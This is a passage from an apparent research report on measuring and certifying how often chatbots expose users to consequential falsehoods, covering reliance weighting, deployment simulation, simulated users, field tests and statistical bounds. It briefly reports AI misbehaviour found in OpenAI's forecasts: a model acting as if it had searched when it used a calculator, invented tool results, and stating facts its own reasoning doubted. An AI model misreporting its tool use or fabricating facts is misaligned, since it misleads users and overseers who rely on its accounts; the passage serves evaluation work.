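Randomised experiments give the clearest evidence, because the researcher decides who receives true advice and who receives false advice. In the usual design, a person answers a question, sees the advice and answers again. For numerical answers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

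Suppose someone guesses that the deadline for appealing a parking fine is 10 days. A chatbot says 30, and the person settles on 25. The weight of advice is (25 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 0.75, so the person moved three-quarters of the way towards the advice. If the true deadline is 14 days, the person's error has grown from 4 days to 11. Another person who also starts at 10, is told the correct figure of 14 and settles on 13 also has a weight of advice of 0.75. If both results were typical, users would give false advice as much weight as true advice.

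The measure is undefined when the first answer already equals the advice. It also captures how far people move their answers, whereas *w*ᵢ above is the probability that they rely on a claim. Either can weight the ratio if all claims use the same scale, but only a probability gives a literal count of the falsehoods people rely on. People can also change their answers on reflection, so the experiment needs a control group that answers twice without advice.

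For multiple-choice questions, researchers often report how frequently people agree with the AI or switch to its answer. Agreement overstates reliance because some people would have chosen that answer anyway. Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore used relative AI reliance, which covers people who begin with a wrong answer and receive correct advice. Nine used relative self-reliance, which covers people who begin with the right answer and receive wrong advice. Neither measure covers people who begin with a wrong answer and receive wrong advice. A certifier should include this case, since people often ask chatbots about things they don't know, and a false answer can make them more confident in a mistaken guess.

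In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured reliance over repeated conversations. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right, always wrong or right half the time, depending on the group.

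When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the consistently accurate model 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, they followed the accurate model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Many real users are closer to the group without feedback because nobody promptly tells them whether an answer was right.

Even feedback had limited effect when people were unsure of their answers. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the last conversation was about a question the participant had little confidence in answering. After four wrong answers in a row, the model still persuaded 61% of participants. Across all groups, it persuaded people 82% of the time when arguing for a false answer and 76% when arguing for a true one, a difference that was not significant. Over the four experiments, arguments for true answers were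 more persuasive than arguments for false ones only when participants were already very confident in their own answer.

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the odds that participants agreed with the chatbot were about three times as high when it was right as when it was wrong. Those participants were free to look things up, while Jones and colleagues excluded people who did. This may explain why the results differ, although visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not predict more accurate answers. A service that links to its sources may therefore need different weights from one that people use without checking.

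How much people rely on an AI also depends on the stakes. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. With nothing at stake, participants with access to the advice answered more questions than those without it, but got fewer right. Rewarding accuracy made participants rely on the AI less and override it more often. Weights from an experiment with little at stake may therefore be too high for decisions that people take seriously.

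Experiments also differ from ordinary use in ways that could raise or lower the weights. Participants who are asked for a first answer have to think before they see the advice, which many chatbot users don't do. The models' task in Jones and colleagues' study was to persuade, whereas a chatbot that makes an unintended error may not argue for it. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used novices, and seven simulated the AI system.

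### Having a judge predict reliance

A language model judge could read each claim in context and estimate how likely the user is to rely on it. It could cover a large sample at low cost, but it may be bad at predicting what people do. Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with a model playing the participants. The simulated participants identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants did. Across scenarios, their scores for identifying conditions showed no relationship with real participants' scores, and their scores for choosing a course of action showed only a weak relationship.

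Predicting reliance from a finished conversation is a different task from playing a patient, and current models may be better at both. The certifier should still check the judge's predictions against a randomised experiment before using them as weights.

A judge who sees only the conversation also knows little about the person. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, 82 of the 199 participants opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 opened them for none. Whether someone opened a website depended heavily on the participant and hardly at all on the question, and people were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong.

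Reliance can cluster among certain users, just as falsehoods can, and this lowers the number of people misled. Suppose each of 1,000 users sees four falsehoods in a month, and users rely on half of all falsehoods on average. If every user has an independent 50% chance of relying on each one, 94% will rely on at least one. If half the users rely on every falsehood they see and the rest rely on none, only 50% will. The average weight is the same in both cases, so a certifier who wants to state how many people were misled needs data on individual users.

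### Whether a certificate should use weights

The main argument for weighting is that an unreliable system can cause harm only to the extent that it persuades people to adopt its conclusions or follow its advice, as Jones and colleagues argue. On this view, an unweighted rate misdirects developers' effort. Removing one of system B's decisive falsehoods prevents 16 times as much reliance on false claims as removing a background one (0.8 against 0.05), but both removals lower the unweighted rate by the same amount.

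Weighting also makes it harder to improve a score with padding. If system B added 1,000 true background remarks without changing how people treated its other claims, its unweighted rate would halve, from 1.5% to 0.75%. Its weighted ratio would fall only from 4.2% to 3.0%, and its relied-on falsehoods would stay at 5.25 per 100 sessions.

The most serious objection to weighting claims by reliance is that the system itself influences how much users rely on them. Experiments on conversational and warm chatbots suggest that tone affects reliance, and so does the way an answer presents its evidence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who received a wrong answer from a language model got the question right 31.8% of the time if the answer came with sources only, 23.1% with sources and an explanation, 21.8% with neither, and 17.2%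 with an explanation only.

A developer who helps people catch mistakes by adding sources deserves some credit. But a developer could also lower the count of relied-on falsehoods by attaching a warning to every answer, which would make people doubt the true ones too. The same study also notes that when a model is much more accurate than its users, giving sources without an explanation can make people less accurate overall.

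For the same reason, a system that people distrust can have a lower count than an equally accurate one that they trust. If a developer halved its system's falsehoods and users trusted the system twice as much as a result, the count would not change. The weighted ratio avoids this problem when trust changes in the same proportion for all claims, but not when trust changes more for some kinds of claims than for others.

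Jones and colleagues' results suggest that this is less of a problem when users get no feedback, since participants without feedback did not learn to distrust the model that was always wrong. But trust can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as advertising or news coverage.

Some would also argue that users are owed the truth whether or not they believe what the system tells them. This fits Evans and colleagues' view, described earlier, that a truthfulness standard should judge statements, not the damage they do. Falsehoods can also harm users who don't believe them. A person who doubts a false answer may spend ten minutes checking it, and one who has learned to doubt everything loses the benefit of the true answers.

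Weights based on one user's behaviour also miss later reliance and reliance by other people. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief with six invented case citations. A chat log might show the lawyers' own reliance, but it would not show that of a judge or opposing lawyer who read the brief. The same applies to a report that a chatbot writes and the user sends to colleagues. A certifier could partly allow for this by setting a minimum weight for claims in any text the user is likely to pass on.

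Finally, weighting makes the result less stable. In the example, system B's six decisive falsehoods make up 91% of its weighted total. If the judge had found eight, the weighted ratio would have risen from 4.2% to 5.5%, but the unweighted rate only from 1.5% to 1.7%.

The certifier could address several of these objections by fixing the weights in advance. It could define a few types of claim, such as direct answers, recommendations and background, and measure how much people rely on each in a randomised experiment. The participants should resemble the public, and the false claims should be written in the same neutral style whichever system is being tested. Every developer would then face the same weights, so making a chatbot warmer or less trusted would not change its score. The certifier would need to repeat the experiment every year or two as people's habits change.

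Fixed weights also have a drawback: they don't reflect changes in how persuasive a system is. If a new version made users twice as likely to believe its mistakes, its weighted ratio would stay the same. To detect this, the certifier would need to estimate relied-on falsehoods per session from the system's actual users, preferably using experiments on the live service as well as traces in its logs.

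The certificate should probably keep the unweighted exposure rates as the headline and publish the weighted ratio, with fixed weights, beside them. Exposure rates require fewer assumptions and are consistent with the view that users are owed the truth, while the weighted ratio would reveal a system like B, whose few falsehoods are in the answers people use. The count of relied-on falsehoods is better suited to monitoring harm over time than to comparing developers, because it depends heavily on trust. The certificate should also include the weights and the falsehood rate for each type of claim, so that readers who disagree with the weights can substitute their own.

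## Obtaining conversations that represent real use

To estimate a session exposure rate, an evaluator needs conversations in which the certified model wrote every response and the user replied to what it wrote. Replaying messages that people sent to an old model doesn't produce such conversations, because most of those messages partly respond to what the old model said. Suppose the old model wrongly said that a museum closes on Mondays, and the user replied, "What else could I do on Monday, then?" If the new model has just said that the museum is open on Mondays, this reply makes no sense, and the model may abandon a true statement to fit it. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) gives a similar example from programming, in which a user's complaint about a premature code change is out of place if the new agent never made the change.

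*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) measured how much replaying user messages affects results. It tested whether models kept track of a simulated user's changing requirements, then swapped the user messages in cases where one model had passed and another had failed. The failing model passed 45.8% of the time when given the messages from the passing model's conversation, and the passing model failed 54.2% of the time when given the messages from the failing model's conversation. Replaying messages from a model's own earlier conversation changed only 3.6% of verdicts. Average pass rates were similar with replayed messages (35.0%) and in live conversations (36.5%), so a replayed test can give a plausible average even when many of its verdicts on individual conversations are wrong.

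*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), a paper on training dialogue models, formalizes the general problem. Conversation histories from old logs follow the old model's distribution, so they omit the new model's influence on later turns. The first-falsehood hazard depends on that influence because it is conditional on the model's own earlier responses.

### Four sources of conversations

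| Source | What goes in | What comes out | Rate it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of the deployed system | Real users' conversations with the certified model | Whole sessions, which the service may be able to link by user | Session and user exposure rates, after release |
| Regenerated responses | Real conversations with an older model, cut off at a user message | One new response per conversation | Rate per response, before release |
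| Simulated users | A task or persona, and a language model that plays the user | Whole conversations with an artificial user | Session rate for the simulated users |
| Field tests | Recruited people and assigned tasks | Whole conversations with real people | Session rate for those people and tasks |

Logs are the best source for a certificate, but they exist only once the public is using the model, and outsiders rarely see them. The other sources can provide an estimate before release.

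### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI forecasts a new model's misbehaviour from real conversations. The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with a deployed model. Keep the conversation up to each message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
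2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. The result is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, including harassment, sexual content and lying about tool use. The grader labelled only the final response in each conversation.

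Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This shows that the method separates common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour, but a correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted rates are right. It would be 1 even if every forecast were half the true rate. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

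For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories than assuming no change from the previous model, but it was no more accurate on average. It was more useful when rates changed. Across the releases, it correctly predicted the direction for 84% of the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

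Williams and colleagues separated the error caused by the test environment from the error caused by the conversation prefixes. They measured the environment's effect by having GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own past conversations and comparing the result with its real rate. Any gap had to come from differences between the test set-up and the live service, such as tools that behaved differently. They measured the prefixes' effect by comparing the responses GPT-5.4 regenerated in its own conversations with those it generated in GPT-5.2's. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

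Old prefixes therefore distort a rate per response less than the replay experiment might suggest, at least between similar models. Their age may still matter, because rates in the median category varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this variation. A certifier should use recent prefixes and repeat the measurement.

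Real prefixes also give the model few signs that it is being tested. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was close to that for real conversations.

### Whether the simulation measures falsehoods

One of the 20 categories, "Fabricated Facts", covers only information that the model presents as true after its own written reasoning has indicated otherwise. Williams and colleagues used a simulation to forecast that the rate of such cases would fall by about half, from 267.7 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 to 127.2 for GPT-5.4. The rate instead rose by a fifth, to 322.3.

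"Conceals Uncertainty" covers responses that present uncertain information as certain, and "Lying About Tools" includes invented search results. No category covers honest mistakes, such as a wrong date when the model's reasoning shows no doubt about it. Such mistakes are probably much more common than fabrications. The GPT-5 card found a major factual error in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses, about 15 times the rate of fabricated facts in GPT-5.4, although the models and samples differ.

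A certifier could add consequential falsehoods as a category and use a judge that checks claims against the web. The judge would have to account for the time between the original conversation and the test, because a question about "yesterday's match" in a March conversation has a different answer when a new model receives it in June. Web search results may also have changed in that time.

For programming agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the output of tools, with aids such as the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool output. A discriminator model was then shown a real and a simulated transcript and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had no aids. A similar approach might work for search results, but they did not test it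 on factual questions.

### From a rate per turn to a rate per session

The simulation gives only a rate per response, because it regenerates and grades one response in each conversation. In the running example, that is the 1% rate. A single response doesn't show whether the new model would have said something false earlier in the conversation, or what the user would have asked next.

Williams and colleagues call the method a single-turn approximation. In their preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. But those estimates were rates per turn, so this finding doesn't show that one turn is enough to estimate a rate per session.

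An evaluator could get a rough session rate by regenerating every response in a sampled conversation, each from its original prefix, and counting the conversation as exposed if any new response contained a consequential falsehood. In the running example, this would require grading 5.7 times as many responses as sampling one per session. It would preserve the clustering of errors that occurs because some subjects are harder than others. It would not show how the new model's first error leads to more, but exposure depends only on the first error.

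This method is a new proposal with two weaknesses. The later user messages still respond to the old model, and the new model may copy the old model's falsehoods from the prefixes. Comparing the results with and without conversations in which the old model erred would give some idea of how much this copying matters, although the error-free conversations may also be easier. Neither problem arises with logs from after the release, where the evaluator can grade whole sessions.

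OpenAI used the simulation for the harassment forecast in its GPT-5.6 card. It simulated only Sol, one of the three GPT-5.6 models, and forecast only disallowed content, not falsehoods. When OpenAI simulated the older GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. The company could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. A certifier should require the developer to keep the old version of the simulation running until the forecast has been checked.

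The card also describes the sampling differently. Williams and colleagues drew user turns uniformly, so a conversation with 10 turns was five times as likely to contribute as one with two. OpenAI's card says it sampled conversations uniformly and regenerated the final response in each. If this is literally true, every conversation had equal weight, yet the card reports cases per 100,000 turns. The wording may be a simplification, since the response the grader labels comes last in the transcript under either method.

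The two ways of sampling can give different rates. Suppose that in the running example, 2% of responses in the 10-response sessions contain a falsehood, compared with 0.5% in shorter sessions. Sampling by turn then gives a rate of 1.5%, and sampling by conversation gives 1.1%. Using only final responses can also bias the result if the error rate rises over a conversation, as in the earlier example where errors lead to more errors. Neither way of sampling gives the share of conversations that contain at least one falsehood.

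### Simulated users

A language model that simulates the user can reply to the new model's responses, so it can help produce whole conversations before release. HALLUHARD generated its follow-up questions this way. The main question is how closely simulated users resemble real ones.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people. Both played airline and retail customers in 165 tasks with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but it succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. The simulated customers tended to give more details at once and to complain less when something went wrong. With GPT-4o as the customer, 49.0% of messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of messages from people.

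The best simulator scored 76.0 on the researchers' 100-point index of similarity to people, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Telling one simulator about the differences made some of its behaviour more human, but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

The study used role-played service tasks and didn't measure falsehoods. A simulated user who supplies every detail probably leaves the model less to guess, which would lower the exposure rate. A simulated user who rarely objects will prompt fewer corrections, which would raise the share of sessions that end with a falsehood uncorrected.

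Conversation length also affects the session rate. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real multi-turn conversations with simulated ones about the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words over 7.0 turns. Simulators based on general-purpose models produced 309 to 2,102 words over 4.3 to 7.0 turns, with much more positive feedback and more personal details. If 1% of responses contained a falsehood and every conversation had the average length for its source, 6.8% of the real conversations would contain at least one falsehood, compared with 4.2% of those from the simulator with the shortest conversations.

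UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, was closer to real users than ordinary models were on most measures, but some ordinary models came closer to the real distribution of conversation lengths. An evaluator can reduce this problem by drawing each simulated conversation's length from the service's logs, but when real users stop also depends on what the model tells them.

Another approach is to simulate the user from a particular recorded session. Kim and colleagues did this for 89 programming sessions by listing what the user wanted, what would satisfy them and what led them to make each request. A judge model rated the simulator's replies 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the real user's next message, but 44.9 when the simulator had to write three replies in a row. The simulator also asked for work that the real user had never requested, and each extra request leads to another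 response that could contain a falsehood.

In TurnFlow, replacing the language model behind the simulated user changed each tested model's pass rate by at most 4%, but the simulated users could all be unrealistic in the same ways. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare AI agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. For a certificate, simulated users are therefore better suited to comparing models than to estimating the share of real sessions exposed to falsehoods.

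### Field tests with recruited people

NIST's pilot of the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) evaluation included field tests. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to the abstract by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. The pilot's report, AI 700-2 (NIST, 2025), defines a session as one tester paired with one application. This avoids having to decide where one session in a log ends and the next begins, but such a session may not resemble one in ordinary use.

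Field testers first chatted about any topic they liked. They then used applications to learn about a television series without spoilers, plan a meal and plan a trip. They could exchange as many messages as they wanted and stopped when they felt they had the information they needed. Other testers, called red teamers, tried to make the applications fail. In the trip-planning task, red teamers tried to get the application to make confident but false statements, such as giving driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

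After the travel task, field testers rated whether the application had given them information that was not factual and how likely they were to take the recommended trip. The first rating covers only the falsehoods testers noticed, and the second roughly measures reliance. In the published example for one travel application, the risk score based on annotators' labels of the field tests was higher than the one based on the testers' own answers (3.06 against 1.67 out of 10), although the two scores cover different questions.

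Field tests can also give different results from fixed prompts. One travel application had a risk score of 0.72 with fixed prompts and 2.36 in the field. A meal-planning application had a higher score with fixed prompts (6.30) than in the field (2.80).

The pilot doesn't provide a session exposure rate, because its scores combine several kinds of judgement and its 508 annotated dialogues include fixed prompts and deliberate attacks as well as field tests. Even if all 508 had been ordinary sessions, a 1% exposure rate would have produced only about five exposed sessions. A NIST planning document envisaged field tests with several thousand people over multiple sessions, which would be more useful for measuring user exposure. Participants would still need to use the service for their own purposes, because assigned tasks determine what they ask about and how much they use it.

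### Access to logs and users' privacy

Even a developer with full logs usually studies only some of them. The conversations in OpenAI's simulation study came from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, outside software and the Codex programming tool. The GPT-5.6 forecast excluded users who had opted out and conversations with media other than text.

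These exclusions could bias a falsehood rate, because people who upload contracts or medical reports may ask harder questions than others. Suppose the exclusions remove 30% of sessions and the remaining sessions have an exposure rate of 5.5%. If the excluded sessions had twice that rate, the rate for the whole service would be 7.2%. The certificate should therefore name the products and users it covers and state the estimated share of all sessions they represent.

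The user exposure rate is also difficult to measure because it requires linking each person's sessions. Williams and colleagues used conversations from which OpenAI had removed account identifiers, and Sharma and colleagues examined each Claude transcript separately. Both choices protect privacy, but they prevent the researchers from counting how many people saw at least one falsehood.

A developer could calculate the user exposure rate internally without building a readable history of any user. It could give each user a random code for one week, have an automated judge mark their sessions, count the codes with at least one exposed session and then delete the codes. People would still have to read some transcripts to check the judge, and the rate would still exclude users who had opted out.

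In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on 87 papers and three workshops with government and outside experts to describe wider obstacles to studying live systems. They found no trusted standards for monitoring methods, little research on how people and AI systems influence each other, and a shortage of reliable correct answers to check outputs against. Following users over a long period also adds costs.

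Outside access is even harder because logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and its privacy commitments to business customers may also prevent sharing. The report also cites a warning that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activities could help outsiders identify its user, even without a name. An auditor needs timestamps to apply a session rule based on inactivity, so it may be safer for the auditor to run the calculation on the developer's systems and take away only the totals.

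Auditors without access to private conversations can use public datasets. The best known is WildChat, whose creators gave people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 if they agreed to the release of their anonymised conversations. Williams and colleagues had each of three newer models regenerate the final response in 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on these responses were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

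An outside grader also can't read the model's private reasoning, which makes some kinds of misbehaviour harder to assess. This matters less for falsehoods, since a judge can check a statement against the facts. But WildChat's complete conversations are with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so grading the existing responses gives a rate of falsehoods per conversation only for those models. Using WildChat to test a current model requires regenerating the responses or simulating the user, and the questions still come from people who agreed several years ago to have their conversations published in return for free access.

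## Estimating the rate and writing the certificate

An evaluator estimates a session exposure rate from logs by drawing sessions at random, labeling every response and counting the sessions that contain a consequential falsehood. A certificate also needs an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true rate is unlikely to exceed. The bound depends on how many sessions the evaluator drew, how many users they came from and how often the judge was wrong.

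### Drawing and labelling the sample

The evaluator lists every eligible session in the period and samples them with equal probability. For a user exposure rate, the evaluator lists users instead and labels everything each selected user received during the window.

Labelling only part of each session saves money but underestimates the share of exposed sessions. In the running example, 9.6% of 10-response sessions are exposed, but an evaluator who checks three of the ten responses will find only 3.0% exposed. The simple formula can convert 3.0% back to 9.6% only because errors in this example are independent. In the earlier example where some sessions are riskier than others, checking three responses finds 2.4% of sessions exposed, which the formula would scale up to 7.9%, although the true share is 5.3%.

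Having the judge stop at each session's first falsehood saves little reading, because at a 1% rate the judge would still read about 9.6 of every 10 responses.

Sampling users takes many labels because a few users receive most of the responses. In a large service with the running example's mix, 1,000 randomly drawn users would require about 14,600 labels, 10,000 of them for about 50 heavy users. The estimate of 8.7% would have a standard error of 0.89 percentage points. With the same number of labels, an evaluator could instead draw about 1,750 light, 290 regular and 27 heavy users and weight each group by its share of all users, which would reduce the standard error to 0.54 points.

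### From a count to an upper bound

A sample without any exposed sessions doesn't show that the rate is zero. Quality engineers have the same problem when they test a batch of parts and none fails. Quality Digest gives the usual formula for the number of tests needed:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

Here *C* is the confidence level and *R* is the share of units that must be free of faults. For 95% confidence that at least 99% are free of faults, the required sample is 299 units, which Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* also gives. If 1% of sessions were exposed, the chance of drawing 299 sessions with no exposure would be 0.99^299, or just under 5%. So finding no exposure in 299 sessions supports the claim that at most 1% of sessions are exposed, at 95% confidence. At 10 responses per session, the judge has to label 2,990 responses. A limit of 0.1% would require 2,995 sessions.

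The 95% means that a service whose true rate is above the limit would pass less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a service that has passed has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on the rates such services usually have.

Allowing no exposed sessions at all is hard on good services. If the true rate is 0.2%, well within the limit, the service still has a 45% chance of failing because at least one exposed session turns up among the 299. The evaluator can instead draw a larger sample and allow a few exposures, using the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound. After finding *x* exposed sessions among *n*, the evaluator looks for the rate *U* at which the chance of finding *x* or fewer would be exactly 5%:

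Σ C(*n*, *i*) *U*^*i* (1 − *U*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05, summing over *i* from 0 to *x*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* sessions from *n*. Any rate higher than *U* would have made a count this low even less likely. Most statistical software can calculate *U* directly, as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *x* + 1 and *n* − *x*. To meet a 1% limit, a sample of 1,000 sessions can include at most four exposed sessions, because four give a bound of 0.91% and five give 1.05%.

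The next table shows the smallest samples that can support "at most 1% of sessions" at 95% confidence.

| Exposed sessions allowed | Sessions needed | Labels at 10 responses each | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,990 | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 4,730 | 76% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 6,280 | 87% | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 10,490 | 98% | 57% |

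These are one-sided bounds, which suit a certificate because the concern is that the true rate is higher than claimed. Software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so its upper end for 299 clean sessions is 1.23%.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) applies Clopper–Pearson intervals to the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a particular prompt. Many evaluations still report no uncertainty, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for calculating it. Those that report it often use the normal approximation, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that this interval has zero width when the count is zero. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals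 labelled 95% contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues generally prefer the Wilson score interval to Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too wide. The Wilson interval makes sense for comparing models, where an interval only has to be right at the stated rate on average. A certifier has more reason to want a guarantee that the interval is right at least that often. The one-sided Wilson bound would support a 1% limit after only 268 clean sessions, but a service with a true rate of 1% would pass that test 6.8% of the time.

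The evaluator should fix the sample size before looking at any labels. A service with a true rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-session test on one attempt, but a 22% chance of passing at least once in five. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes bounds that are meant to hold whenever the evaluator stops sampling. These bounds use Hoeffding's inequality, which is inefficient at low rates. Even with a single look at the data, the inequality would require almost 15,000 clean sessions to support a 1% limit.

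Some statements will be impossible to check. The cautious choice is to count a session as exposed if the judge can't settle whether it contains a falsehood. Four exposed sessions among 1,049 give a bound of 0.87%, and counting ten undecided sessions as exposed too would raise it to 2.1%. The evaluator should publish both figures.

### Several sessions from the same user

The binomial calculation requires independent sessions. Two sessions from the same person are often similar, because people return to the same subjects, so the second adds less information than a session from someone new. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

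Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of sessions per user and *ρ* is the correlation between sessions from the same user. If 200 users contribute five sessions each and *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, so the 1,000 sessions carry as much information as about 714 independent ones.

For its clustered surveys, the US National Center for Health Statistics puts the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which works well for proportions near zero. With three exposed sessions among the 1,000, this adjustment raises the upper bound from 0.77% to about 0.91%.

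When users have different numbers of sessions, using the average as *m* understates the design effect. The correct *m* is the sum of the users' squared session counts divided by the total number of sessions. In the running example, users average 2.55 sessions, which would give a design effect of 1.16 at a correlation of 0.1. The correct *m* is 9.6, because the 50 heavy users have 20 sessions each, and the design effect is 1.86.

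Clustering can have a much larger effect than this. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Allowing for clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large, which is equivalent to cutting the sample to about a ninth of its size. On another reading test, the standard error was only 1.10 times as large. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions, and a certificate should likewise report the number of users alongside the number of sessions.

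A sample with no exposed sessions can't be used to estimate how strongly exposure clusters by user. For estimates based on zero events, NCHS uses the actual sample size and has an official review the result before publication. This is too lenient for a certificate. If exposure depended entirely on the user, 1,000 clean sessions from 200 people would give only as much information as 200 independent sessions, and the upper bound would be 1.5% instead of 0.3%. Drawing sessions at random from a service with millions of users mostly avoids the problem, since the sample will seldom include the same person twice. Measuring a user exposure rate also avoids it, because each person counts once.

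### How judge errors add up

The bounds so far assume that every label is correct, but a judge passes some false responses and flags some that contain no consequential falsehood. Its sensitivity is the share of false responses it flags, and its specificity is the share of the other responses it passes.

Suppose a model judge has a specificity of 99% on each response. It will flag 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, of 10-response sessions that contain no falsehood, so a perfectly truthful system would appear to produce falsehoods in nearly a tenth of its sessions. Even with a specificity of 99.9%, the figure would be 1.0%, enough to reach a 1% limit.

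Suppose that 1% of responses are false, and that the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of true responses. It then flags 0.9% of all responses correctly and 0.99% by mistake, for a total of 1.89%. At that rate, 1 − 0.9811^10, or 17.4%, of 10-response sessions have at least one flag, but only 9.6% contain a false response.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), mainly covers capability tests and excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A falsehood certificate probably relies on the excluded kind of test, but it needs the check at least as much because falsehoods are so rare.

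### Correcting the judge's count

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards to the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and comes from work on imperfect medical tests, does this for responses:

True rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.0189 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0089 / 0.89, or 1.0%. The correction works only if the judge is more likely to flag a false response than a true one, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes.

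The same error rates give the wrong result for sessions. With a flagged share of 17.4%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the formula gives 18.4%, which is further from the true 9.6% than the uncorrected figure. For 10-response sessions, the judge's specificity is 90.4%, because it has ten chances to raise a false alarm in a clean session. Its sensitivity is 91.2%, because a false alarm elsewhere in an exposed session can get the session flagged even if the judge misses the falsehood. With these two rates, the formula gives 9.6%.

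An evaluator usually can't derive session-level error rates this way, because a judge that misunderstands a subject may make the same mistake throughout a session. People have to label whole sessions and compare their verdicts with the judge's. The sessions also have to be the right lengths, because specificity depends on length. If false alarms were independent, the example judge's specificity would be 98% for sessions of two responses and 61% for sessions of 50.

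The error rates are estimates, so the final bound has to include their uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that combines the uncertainty from the main sample with that from the human-checked calibration sample. In the paper's simulations of a weaker judge, intervals based on the judge's raw scores almost never contained the true value, except at a few accuracy levels. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

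At low falsehood rates, most of the uncertainty comes from estimating how often the model judge labels truthful responses false. If the true rate is 1% and people check the judge's specificity on 1,000 truthful responses, the corrected estimate has a margin of about ±0.7 percentage points, even if the judge labels an unlimited number of responses. For this judge, Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the human labels gives a ratio of roughly 16 truthful responses to every false one.

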